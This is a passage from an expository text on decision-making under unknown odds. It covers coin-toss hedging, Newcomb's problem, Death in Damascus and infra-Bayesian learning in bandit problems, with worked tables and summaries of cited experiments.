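| **Hurwicz rule** | 1 − t | 0.5 | 1 − t |

When the state can't depend on the result of the coin toss, tossing raises the pessimist's guarantee from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the optimist's best case from 1 to 0.5. A Hurwicz chooser tosses the coin if t is above one half. Minimax regret also favours tossing, since the maximum regret is 0.5 with the coin and 1 with either act alone. If the state can depend on the result, the coin changes none of the scores in the table.

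A predictor that knows only the odds can't reduce the pessimist's guarantee. If she tosses a fair coin, she can still expect 0.5 whichever state the predictor picks. If the coin is biased, the predictor could pick the state in which the likelier act yields nothing, so she should keep the odds even.

The same pattern holds for any two acts f and g. Let the coin select f with probability k and g with probability 1 − k, and let P be a set of distributions for a state that doesn't depend on the coin. For every p in P, the coin's expected utility is k × E(p, f) + (1 − k) × E(p, g), and this sum is:

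- at least k × low(f) + (1 − k) × low(g), because neither act's expected utility is below its lowest value
- at most k × high(f) + (1 − k) × high(g), because neither act's expected utility is above its highest value

These limits apply to every p, so they also apply to the coin's lowest and highest values. The limits are what the coin is worth when the state can depend on the result. Hiding the result therefore can't lower the coin's value for the pessimist or raise it for the optimist. The optimist has no reason to toss even a hidden coin, because an average of two best cases can't be higher than the better of them.

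### Whether a coin removes the uncertainty

Economists disagree about whether people should, or do, value a coin as a hedge. Raiffa argued that someone betting on a colour from an urn of unknown composition can get an even chance of winning by letting a coin pick the colour. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, objects that this argument values the toss separately for each colour of ball. One can also value it separately for heads and for tails, and then the chooser faces an uncertain bet whichever way the coin lands. Saito considers both views legitimate and weights the hedged value by δ and the unhedged value by 1 − δ, where δ expresses how far the chooser believes that the coin removes the uncertainty. In the example with left and right, a pessimist would value the coin at 0.5δ.

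In other models the order of events matters. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) describes someone who believes that nature settles part of the uncertainty before she moves and the rest afterwards, so randomizing may remove only some of it. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) describes someone who dislikes tossing a coin before the state is settled. Suppose she can bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing, and knows little about either city. In this model she can narrow her set of probabilities with mental effort. She can concentrate on one city if she chooses the bet herself, but has to think about both if a coin will choose it.

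When the unknown state is a forecast, whether the coin hedges depends partly on whether the predictor can know how it lands. If the predictor can't, the forecast doesn't depend on the result, even if the predictor makes it after the toss. If the predictor can foresee the result, tossing the coin after the forecast doesn't help. The order of the toss and the forecast matters only as evidence of what the predictor could know.

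Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested whether people use the hedge. One urn held 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mixture. Participants could bet on white, green or yellow. Letting a fair coin choose between green and yellow wins half the time, which is better than the 49 percent chance from white. Some groups could choose this coin as a fourth option. A third party would toss it after the experimenters had drawn the balls, and the experimenters would then place the bet it selected. Some groups also watched two short videos, one explaining the hedge and the other pointing out that neither side of the coin leads to a bet with known odds. The shares who bet on white were:

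| | No videos | Both videos |
|---|---|---|
| **No coin on offer** | 45% | 58% |
| **Coin on offer** | 37% | 23% |

Each group had between 54 and 60 people, and neither change between columns is statistically reliable. The gap between 58 and 23 percent is much clearer, though Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. This gap suggests that many people accept the hedge when someone else will carry it out. Without that offer, they may not think of it or follow the reasoning, or they may have no coin or not trust themselves to obey it. Even after both videos, 23 percent chose white over a coin that gave them a better chance, which no standard theory of aversion to unknown odds explains.

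Experiments can also contain a hedge by accident, because experimenters often ask several questions and pay for one at random. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, 2022) reports that about half of the participants who disliked unknown odds treated all the questions as a single problem, so the random payment could protect them as a coin would. The other half treated each question separately.

### Death in Damascus

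In a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where he will be and will wait there. If surviving is worth 1 and dying 0, the payoffs are the same as for left and right, with Death's location as the state.

His chance of surviving depends on how likely he is to stay and on what Death knows. The table assumes that a Death who knows the odds waits in the likelier city:

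| Chance of staying | Death knows the odds | Death draws a sample | Death knows the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **90%** | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |
| **50%** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Bell and colleagues use the version with a sample. If the man stays with probability k, he survives with probability 2k(1 − k), which is highest when he flips a fair coin. Every best policy in this problem is random, whereas ordinary problems, where only acts matter, always have at least one best policy that is deterministic.

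A pessimist will toss a coin if they think Death can't foresee the result, because tossing guarantees a 0.5 chance of survival. An optimist picks a city and hopes Death has gone to the other one.

*Dicing with death*, an essay on an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, adds a small fee for the coin. Causal decision theory seems to recommend refusing to pay, although the coin reduces the chance of death from about 1 to one half. Suppose the man thinks Death is in Damascus with probability q. He then expects to survive with probability q if he flees and 1 − q if he stays. One of these is always at least one half, so the coin is never worth a fee. But this calculation needs a single value of q. If he reasons causally but admits every value of q, his worst-case chance of survival is 0 in each city, and under the worst-case rule he pays for the coin.

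The causal chooser also has trouble settling on whether to stay or flee, because expecting to do either gives him a reason to do the other. *Functional Decision Theory* considers one way for him to reach a stable state of mind, which is to use a pseudorandom source whose output looks random to him but which Death can calculate. He then has no reason to change his mind, because he doesn't know where he will go, but Death can still predict it and will be waiting for him there.

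### The heaven value and the coin

The Nirvana trick assumes that the chooser picks an act for certain. With a heaven value of 100 for every misprediction, a fair coin does far better in Newcomb's problem than either act:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| **Take two boxes** | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| **Fair coin** | 55 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

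Whatever the forecast is, the coin has an even chance of contradicting it. The pessimist therefore tosses the coin for the chance of getting the heaven value, although that value was meant to keep mispredictions out of her calculation. A coin with a probability of about 0.52 of selecting one box would score slightly higher, at 52.9. An infinite heaven value makes the problem worse, because every coin that could select either act then scores infinity, however biased it is.

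Her actual expected payoff would be 10 times the chance that the opaque box is full, plus the chance that she takes both boxes. If the predictor fills the box with the same odds as her coin, this comes to 5.5, whether the predictor flips a separate coin or foresees the result of hers. Nozick originally specified that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes, in which case a fair coin would give her only 0.5. Neal finds this restriction on the chooser unmotivated, but points out that the predictor can't be as accurate as the problem requires if the coin is unpredictable.

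Lowering the heaven value to exactly 10 would remove the temptation, because one-boxing would then guarantee the highest payoff in the table. At any value above 10, some coin beats one-boxing. But the chooser would have to know the best payoff from a correct forecast before setting the value, and she needs a much larger value when she has only a small chance of exposing an error, as with the transparent boxes and a predictor that rarely errs.

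One remedy is to assume that the predictor foresees how the coin will land. The worst case is then a correct forecast whichever way it lands. That gives 10 for heads and 1 for tails, an average of 5.5, so the pessimist goes back to taking one box.

Kosoy and Appel instead restricted their early theory to deterministic policies, which specify a single act for each situation. The agent can still toss a coin, but tossing it is an act that the predictor can forecast, and the coin is part of the environment. Appel points out that this approach also covers coins that are biased, missing or visible to others. In Newcomb's problem, tossing the coin would be a third act. If the predictor correctly forecasts this act and fills the box with the same odds, the expected payoff is 5.5, so the pessimist again prefers one box.

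In Newcomb's problem, the optimist with a hell value prefers taking one box to tossing the coin. With hell at −100, the coin scores −45 if the forecast is one-boxing and −49.5 if it is two-boxing, so its best case is −45, compared with 10 for taking one box. By the general inequality, the coin's best case can't exceed 5.5, the average of the two acts' best cases, whatever the hell value.

In Death in Damascus, this resistance harms the optimist. Each city scores 0 because a correct forecast means death, while a coin scores −50 because it has an even chance of proving Death wrong. She therefore picks a city and expects to die, even if a coin would give her an even chance of surviving. Treating the toss as a separate act helps here too. If Death can forecast that the agent will toss the coin but not how it will land, a correct forecast of the toss is worth 0.5, so both the pessimist with a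 heaven value and the optimist with a hell value toss the coin.

### A program facing a predictor that reads its odds

Aryal and colleagues used a predictor that sees the odds in their Newcomb experiment, so they didn't need a heaven value. Their program chooses k, its probability of taking one box, from a list of candidates. With accuracy R between 0.5 and 1, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability k × (2R − 1) + (1 − R), as if it sampled independently from the program's odds with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise guessed at random. If R is 1, it forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the program takes one box, and if R is 0.5, the forecast doesn't depend on the program's odds.

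With prizes of 10 and 1, the program's expected reward is 11 − 10R + k × (20R − 11). The term in brackets is positive when R is above 0.55, so the program should always take one box, and negative when R is below 0.55, so it should always take both. At exactly 0.55, the expected reward is 5.5 whatever the odds. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program consistently chose the best policy and switched policies at an accuracy of 0.55.

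The program was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test involved no learning and no Knightian uncertainty. The result shows that the program can calculate with a forecast that depends on its own odds, but any method that maximizes expected reward over policies would have made the same choices.

Pessimism would have made a difference if the program had received only a range for the accuracy. Here is a worked calculation for a range from 0.5 to 0.9:

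| | Accuracy 0.5 | Accuracy 0.9 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always one box** | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| **Always two boxes** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Fair coin** | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Without a coin, the pessimist and the optimist would both take one box. If a coin is available, the pessimist tosses it and the optimist still takes one box. When the coin is tossed, the predictor forecasts one-boxing half the time however accurate it is, so the expected payoff is always 5.5. The pessimist tosses the coin whenever 0.55 lies strictly inside the range of possible accuracies, because each act alone then has a worst case below 5.5.

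This hedge works even if the predictor foresees how the coin will land, as long as its accuracy is the same after heads as after tails. If it could be right half the time about one-boxing but 90 percent of the time about two-boxing, the worst case for flipping the coin would fall to 3.5, and the pessimist would take one box.

Aryal and colleagues report that their method also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus. With the same forecast formula, deciding by a fair coin gives a 50% chance of survival however accurate the predictor is, while always staying or always fleeing gives a chance of only 1 − R.

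### Choosers who have no odds

A coin has known odds even if nobody can foresee the result. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether people might be unpredictable in a stronger sense, so that no physical device could assign reliable probabilities to a person's choices without destroying the person. He calls this Knightian freedom. The random decay of a radioactive atom doesn't count, because its probabilities can be calculated from physics.

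Aaronson applies the idea to Newcomb's problem in three steps:

1. The chooser could base her decision on anything she knows, such as whether the name of a childhood friend has an odd number of letters.
2. A predictor that reliably foresees her decision therefore needs a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of her.
3. If nobody can copy a mind perfectly, nobody can build such a predictor.

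The third step depends on physics. Quantum mechanics forbids making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, and chaotic processes in the brain might amplify tiny differences until they affect a decision. Aaronson regards whether this happens as an open empirical question, and he warns that the puzzles that copied minds would create are not evidence that copying is impossible. If copying is possible, he would, like Neal, take one box because the chooser might be the simulation.

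If Aaronson's free choosers exist, a predictor can't learn their odds, draw a reliable sample or foresee the result. The simplest form of the Nirvana trick assumes that the predictor is never wrong, so it would then describe an impossible situation.

One reply is that Newcomb's problem doesn't need a perfect predictor, since an evidential chooser takes one box whenever the accuracy is above 55 percent. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next from patterns in earlier presses, and it was right about 70 percent of the time. He also cites a brain-scanning experiment that predicted, four or more seconds ahead and with about 60 percent accuracy, which of two buttons people would press. At 70 percent accuracy, one-boxing would be worth 7 and two-boxing 4.

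Aaronson accepts that people are somewhat predictable, since advertisers could not otherwise influence them, and his argument concerns predictors that are nearly always right. The reply therefore doesn't undermine his argument about copying, but it shows that the conflict between one-boxing and two-boxing would remain even without a perfect predictor. Pressing keys at random is very different from thinking hard about a million dollars, though, so a chooser can't assume that the same accuracy applies to her. If her choices have no reliable odds, she may have only a range for the predictor's accuracy. If that range includes 0.55, the pessimist who counts her policy as evidence would do best to toss a coin, which would also give her choice odds that the predictor could know.

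## Repeating the choice and learning from it

A chooser who meets the same predictor many times can learn how it works only if her choices test it. Suppose she plays Newcomb's game every day, with the usual prizes of 10 and 1, and considers three hypotheses: the predictor is always right, the opaque box is always full, or the opaque box is always empty.

| | Always right | Always full | Always empty | Lowest | Highest |
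|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Take two boxes** | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

On the first day, the pessimist and the optimist both take two boxes. If the predictor is always right, each of them gets 1, which rules out the hypothesis that the box is always full. The optimist now compares 10 for one box with 1 for two, so from the second day on she takes one box and gets 10. The pessimist still compares 0 for one box with 1 for two, so she keeps taking both. Her payoff of 1 fits both of the remaining hypotheses, so she never learns that the predictor is accurate, and she gets 9 less each day than she would by taking one box.

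### Optimism as a way of exploring

The simplest problem of this kind is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. In each round a learner pulls one of several arms and gets a reward from that arm's unknown distribution. Regret here is the total reward she could expect so far from always pulling the best arm, minus the total she can expect from her own method.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the standard optimistic method, the upper confidence bound rule. For N rounds with rewards between −1 and 1, the learner pulls each arm once. After that she always pulls the arm with the highest score, which is its average reward so far plus a margin of 2 × √(ln N / number of pulls). Here is a worked example with N = 1,000:

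| | Pulls | Average | Margin | Average plus margin | Average minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arm A** | 100 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| **Arm B** | 10 | 0.1 | 1.66 | 1.76 | −1.56 |

The rule selects B, although B has done worse, because ten pulls are weak evidence. If B keeps averaging 0.1, its score drops below A's after 23 more pulls and the learner goes back to A. If the first ten pulls were unlucky and B really averages 0.8, the extra pulls will reveal this. A pessimist who subtracts the margin pulls A. As long as A keeps averaging 0.5, its score only rises, so she never pulls B again. If B really averages 0.8, she loses 0.3 a round.

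With k arms, the optimistic rule's regret is at most 8√(kN ln N) + 3k. For two arms, this bound is about 0.95 per round over 1,000 rounds, which is a weak guarantee, but 0.04 per round over a million. No method can do much better in general, because every method has a regret of at least √(kN)/10 on some bandit.

This kind of optimism can also be derived from axioms. Under the usual conditions for rational betting, a chooser must accept exactly one side of a bet, apart from borderline cases. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) still requires her to accept at least one side but lets her accept both. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such a chooser, if she meets three further conditions, has a set of probabilities and accepts any bet with a positive expected value under at least one of them. Someone who offered her several bets together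 could exploit this. They reply that her choices come one at a time, and that she may see how a bet turns out only if she accepts it. They think caution makes sense for a chooser who only predicts, but that one who learns by acting has to take risks.

Optimism differs from exploring for its own sake. Suppose one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. A method that seeks out whatever is most uncertain tries the first, although its best case is below the second's worst. An optimist never chooses an option like that. But she would try a third option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85, because its best case is the highest. Someone who weights all the values in each range equally would still choose the second option, because its average is 0.75 and the third's is 0.525.

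Another of their examples has six places in a row. An agent starts at the first, where its reward is 0 per step. The reward is −1 per step at each of the next four places, and either 1 or −1 per step at the last, for as long as the agent stays. Suppose each step counts 10 percent less than the one before. The trip is then worth about 3.1 if the last place is good, and about −6.1 if it is bad and the agent walks back. An agent that gives the two possibilities equal weight expects about −1.5 from the trip, so it stays at the start forever, while an optimistic agent makes the trip and learns which possibility is true.

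Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which says exactly what follows from every act. It repeats three steps:

1. Find the hypothesis and policy that together promise the highest reward.
2. Follow that policy until an observation contradicts the hypothesis.
3. Remove every contradicted hypothesis and start again.

If the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent eventually acts optimally. Contradictions must stop because the list is finite. From then on, the hypothesis the agent follows predicts at least as much reward as the true one, and the agent receives the predicted reward. The agent may never learn which hypothesis is true, but this no longer reduces its reward. The number of serious errors is also limited. With ten hypotheses, rewards between 0 and 1, and the same 10 percent discount, the agent's discounted future reward falls more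 than 0.1 short of the best available on at most 414 steps.

This limit grows with the number of hypotheses, which can be huge. Twenty unknown yes-or-no features of the world give over a million complete hypotheses but only 40 "laws", which are partial hypotheses that each fix a single feature. Sunehag and Hutter show that if an optimist discards laws instead of complete hypotheses, the limit grows only with the number of laws.

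### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The list of predictors in the daily Newcomb game can also include an unforgiving one, which fills the opaque box every day until the chooser first takes both boxes and leaves it empty from then on. An optimist facing this predictor takes both boxes on the first day and gets 11, which seems to confirm her belief that the box is always full. On the second day she gets 1 and discovers her mistake, but she can never again get more than 1 a day. She could have had 10 a day by taking only the opaque box from the start.

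A *trap* is a choice with irrevocable consequences. In the standard example, one of two acts leads to the best possible reward forever and the other to the worst, and nothing indicates which is which. No policy does well both in this version and in the one where the rewards are swapped. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes traps as an open problem for both theories in its title. Theorems about learning usually exclude traps by assuming that no short run of mistakes loses too much reward, but the real world contains them, most importantly death.

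Sunehag and Hutter's guarantee has the same weakness. It counts an agent's errors relative to the best it could still do, so an agent that destroys itself on the first day makes no errors afterwards. They suggest that an agent could first be pessimistic and rule out every act that leads to disaster under some hypothesis, then choose optimistically among the rest. With the unforgiving predictor, the agent would then never take both boxes and would get 10 a day. But if the box is in fact always empty, it would get 0 a day instead of 1. In the standard example, this method rules out both acts, so the agent has to reconsider them.

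### Weights over hypotheses, worst cases inside them

The pessimist in the daily Newcomb game put every hypothesis into one set and took the minimum over all of them. An infra-Bayesian agent instead gives its hypotheses ordinary weights, and each hypothesis may itself be a set of probabilities. The agent scores a policy by finding its lowest expected utility under each hypothesis and taking the weighted sum.

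Appel explained the difference to a reader who wanted an agent at a slot machine to be able to ignore the chance that a meteor will come through the ceiling. Suppose the agent assigns 95 percent probability to the hypothesis that the game continues as normal, and 5 percent to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a meteor. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death whatever the agent does, so it adds the same amount to every act's score and doesn't affect the comparison between acts. The possibility of a meteor that made everything wonderful forever wouldn't affect the comparison either.

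The reader objected that a meteor wouldn't make all acts equal, since tearful goodbyes would still be worth something. A worst-case chooser would then spend much of her time on goodbyes. Appel agreed, but only for a chooser with complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor. Some illustrative utilities show why the weights matter:

| | No meteor | Meteor | Worst case | 95% normal, 5% anything |
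|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Play** | 60 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| **Say goodbye all day** | 10 | 5 | 5 | 9.75 |
| **Call parents briefly, then play** | 59.9 | 4 | 4 | 57.1 |

The worst-case rule without weights recommends spending the day saying goodbye. If weights are added, the possibility of a meteor can change the agent's plans only where a precaution requires very little sacrifice, as with the short phone call.

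Kosoy answered a similar worry about having a stroke in the next few seconds. One of the agent's hypotheses can cap the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this hypothesis will plan accordingly. In her view, infra-Bayesianism assumes the worst only about things that are both unknown and unknowable. This partly answers Soares's complaint that the line between averaging and guarding against the worst case is arbitrary. The agent averages over hypotheses that experience could tell apart, and guards against whatever a hypothesis leaves open. But someone still has to choose the hypotheses and their weights, and a 5 percent weight on "anything could happen" is as hard to justify as any other prior.

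### Learning what is guaranteed

In Kosoy's *imprecise bandits*, each arm has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In every round, an adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and the learner doesn't know the sets in advance. Kosoy measures regret against the highest worst-case value that a learner who knew the sets could guarantee. This target is modest, but it allows for an environment that keeps changing unpredictably. One of her examples is a city setting its traffic lights. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but how these divide between the beach and the cinema may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The city can learn the average total from experience, though the split may remain unpredictable.

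Kosoy's algorithm chooses among hypotheses optimistically and among arms pessimistically:

1. Keep a list of the hypotheses that the evidence hasn't ruled out.
2. For each one, find the arm with the highest worst-case value, and select the hypothesis for which this value is greatest.
3. Pull that hypothesis's arm until the average outcome can narrow the list substantially.
4. Remove the hypotheses that fit the average badly, and repeat.

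Suppose arm 2 always averages between 0.4 and 0.5. Arm 1 averages between 0.6 and 0.9 under one hypothesis and between 0.1 and 0.3 under another. The algorithm picks the first hypothesis, because its guarantee of 0.6 is higher than the 0.4 that arm 2 guarantees, and pulls arm 1. If arm 1 then averages 0.2, the algorithm discards that hypothesis and switches to arm 2. A pessimist who puts both hypotheses into one set sees a worst case of 0.1 for arm 1 and never tries it.

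An agent with equal weights on the two hypotheses would also explore, given enough time. Suppose there are 100 rounds and ten pulls of arm 1 are enough to tell the hypotheses apart. Testing arm 1 and then staying with the better arm guarantees 60 under the first hypothesis and 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.4 = 37 under the second. The average is 48.5, which is better than the 40 she can guarantee by always pulling arm 2. In a single round, she would pull arm 2 instead, because arm 1 scores only 0.35 and arm 2 scores 0.4.

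The regret of Kosoy's algorithm grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the regret per round goes to zero. This result assumes, among other conditions, that outcomes reveal more than the reward and that each hypothesis restricts average outcomes with equations. Kosoy found that hypotheses that only set a limit on the average reward, such as "at least 0.6", often allow no good bound on regret.

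*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much wider range of problems. Its algorithm first estimates what would follow from each act. It then randomizes among acts to keep the largest regret low across the hypotheses that would be hard to tell apart from this estimate. After each round, it removes hypotheses that the record of estimates contradicts.

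The estimates come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimates conflict with it. Total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can profit forever, and these errors must shrink. But if a hypothesis is imprecise, an estimate can agree with it and still be too high. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market's estimate stays at 0.9. To correct such errors, Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the estimated reward is too high.

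They also point out that a learner with low regret does well when its environment isn't adversarial. Several hypotheses can be true at once, such as that an arm yields at least 0.4 and that it yields at least 0.6. In the long run, the learner's average reward roughly matches or exceeds the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. This partly answers the charge that a worst-case chooser wastes evidence. If urn B has been neutral a thousand times and "half the balls are red" is among her hypotheses, she will come to bet accordingly. But she has no guarantee of profiting from good luck that none of her hypotheses describes.

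Appel and Kosoy's algorithm can take far too long to run. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give a fast algorithm for the special case in which arms and outcomes are points in a ball and the restrictions are linear. Their first version keeps a deliberately small estimate of the outcomes the adversary can bring about. Because this estimate can leave out bad outcomes, an arm's worst case can look better than it is. The learner therefore tries promising arms and enlarges the estimate when they do worse than expected. This version pulls each arm it tries for a fixed number of rounds, and its regret grows as the two-thirds power of the total number of rounds. A second version abandons underperforming arms sooner, which reduces the growth to the square root. Over a million rounds, ignoring other factors, this would cut regret from 10,000 to 1,000.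 The AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from the authors' notes.

Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex, as the probabilities of a finite list of results do, then finding the best arm is NP-hard even when the true hypothesis is known, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. A learner may therefore need too much computation to achieve a guarantee that is possible in principle.

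### Keeping to a plan after an observation

A learner also needs a rule for revising her plans as observations come in. She is *dynamically consistent* if she still wants to carry out her original plan after each observation. A worst-case chooser who conditions every distribution in her set can be dynamically inconsistent. With Raiffa's coin and the 90-ball urn, she planned to bet on black after heads and on red or yellow after tails. After seeing heads, however, she would pay to switch her bet to red.

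The infra-Bayesian update prevents the switch. As Aryal and colleagues set it out, each member of the set carries a scale λ, a probability distribution μ and a constant b, and gives a plan the value λ × (expected payoff under μ) + b. After an observation:

1. Keep only the part of μ that agrees with the observation, without rescaling it.
2. Add to b what the plan would have earned, on average, in the branches that the observation rules out.
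3. Take the minimum over the set as before. (A final step rescales all the totals together, which leaves their order unchanged.)

In the urn example, let x be the chance of drawing black, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. After heads, the constant is ½(1 − x), which is what the bet on red or yellow would have earned after tails. Keeping the bet on black is worth ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½ for every x. Switching to red is worth 1/6 + ½(1 − x), which falls to 1/3 when x is 2/3.

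| After heads | Ordinary conditioning | Infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the bet on black** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Switch to red** | 1/3 | 1/3 |

She keeps her bet and pays no fee. The bet on black hedges the bet she would have made after tails, and the constant accounts for this hedge. With a single distribution, the constant is the same for both acts and doesn't affect the choice, so the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. But her choice now depends on a bet she can no longer win. Anyone who thinks only the remaining possibilities should count will reject this update, just as they would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

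Sticking to the original plan doesn't help if the plan itself chooses badly after a good outcome. Suppose a learner receives 1 with an unknown probability p between 0 and 1, and can then take another 1 or nothing. Always taking the second 1 has an expected value of 1 + p, while taking it only if the first didn't arrive has an expected value of 1. Both plans are worth 1 in the worst case, where p is 0, so the worst-case rule lets her refuse the second 1 after receiving the first. If p is known to be at least 0.01, always taking the second 1 has the better worst case, 1.01 rather than 1. A little noise helped the pessimist with the transparent boxes in a similar way.

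*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an agent that has learned that hot stoves burn but expects the worst of everything else. When the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, events have gone better than any of its hypotheses can explain. It has no plan for such luck, so it has no reason not to touch the stove. The remedy is to include laws that account for most of the good things that happen, but nobody has a clear idea how detailed those laws would have to be.

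### Two bandit experiments

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian program on two bandits. In the first, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities within these ranges at every step, so past rewards don't help predict future ones. The program always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and its worst-case regret is lower than that of a Bayesian program certain of an unfavourable pair of probabilities.

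Arm 2 is ahead by 0.1 at both ends of the range, so this result doesn't favour pessimism. The optimist compares 0.8 with 0.7 and also pulls arm 2, as does every Hurwicz chooser. Minimax regret selects arm 2 too, since its largest shortfall is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with equal weights over the ranges would do the same. If arm 1's range were, say, 0.3 to 0.9, the optimist would switch to arm 1 and the test would separate the attitudes.

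The second experiment contains a danger. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the programs have to find out which is which. In a safe world nothing else happens. In a risky world the better-paying arm occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program gives weights to the two arrangements of the arms but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian programs have a probability for that too. "Greedy" means that a program always pulls the arm that currently looks best:

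| Chance of a risky world | Program | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| **99%** | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| **99%** | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| **1%** | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| **1%** | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian program does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. A Bayesian program that explores by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses does about as badly with the wrong prior, with a median regret of 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian program's median regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian with the right prior.

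The figures fit a game of 100 rounds in which each pull of the dangerous arm has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. In a risky world, each such pull then loses 9.6 on average, while in a safe world, avoiding that arm loses 0.4 per round. So in its median run, the infra-Bayesian program pulls the dangerous arm once in mostly risky worlds and the worse arm 99 times in mostly safe worlds.

If the chance of a risky world is c, pulling the higher-reward arm loses 9.6c on average and avoiding it loses 0.4(1 − c), ignoring anything the learner might find out. Avoiding it is better when c is above 4 percent. The infra-Bayesian program allows every value of c, so it always avoids the arm. A worst-case chooser with evidence that c is at most 3 percent would pull it. Most of the regret of 39.6 therefore comes from the width of the set of values the program allows, and with a narrower set the worst-case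 rule would have given the better recommendation.

The experiment didn't include an optimist, but one can estimate her regret. She assumes that the world is safe until a catastrophe occurs. In a risky world, if she knows from the start which arm gives the larger reward, she pulls it about 63 times on average before the first catastrophe or the end of the game. Her average regret is then about 609, close to the median for the Bayesian with the wrong prior, while in a safe world it is zero.

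Aryal and colleagues concede that their program's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas in Kosoy's bandits it grows only as the square root. Part of the difference is that they measure regret differently. Aryal and colleagues compare the program with a player who knows whether the world is safe, while Kosoy compares a learner with the best guarantee available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. If the adversary may decide whether the world is safe or risky, a program that always pulls the worse arm has almost no regret by Kosoy's measure. If it is a fact the learner could discover, "safe" and "risky" should be separate hypotheses, and the program would need a prior over them after all.
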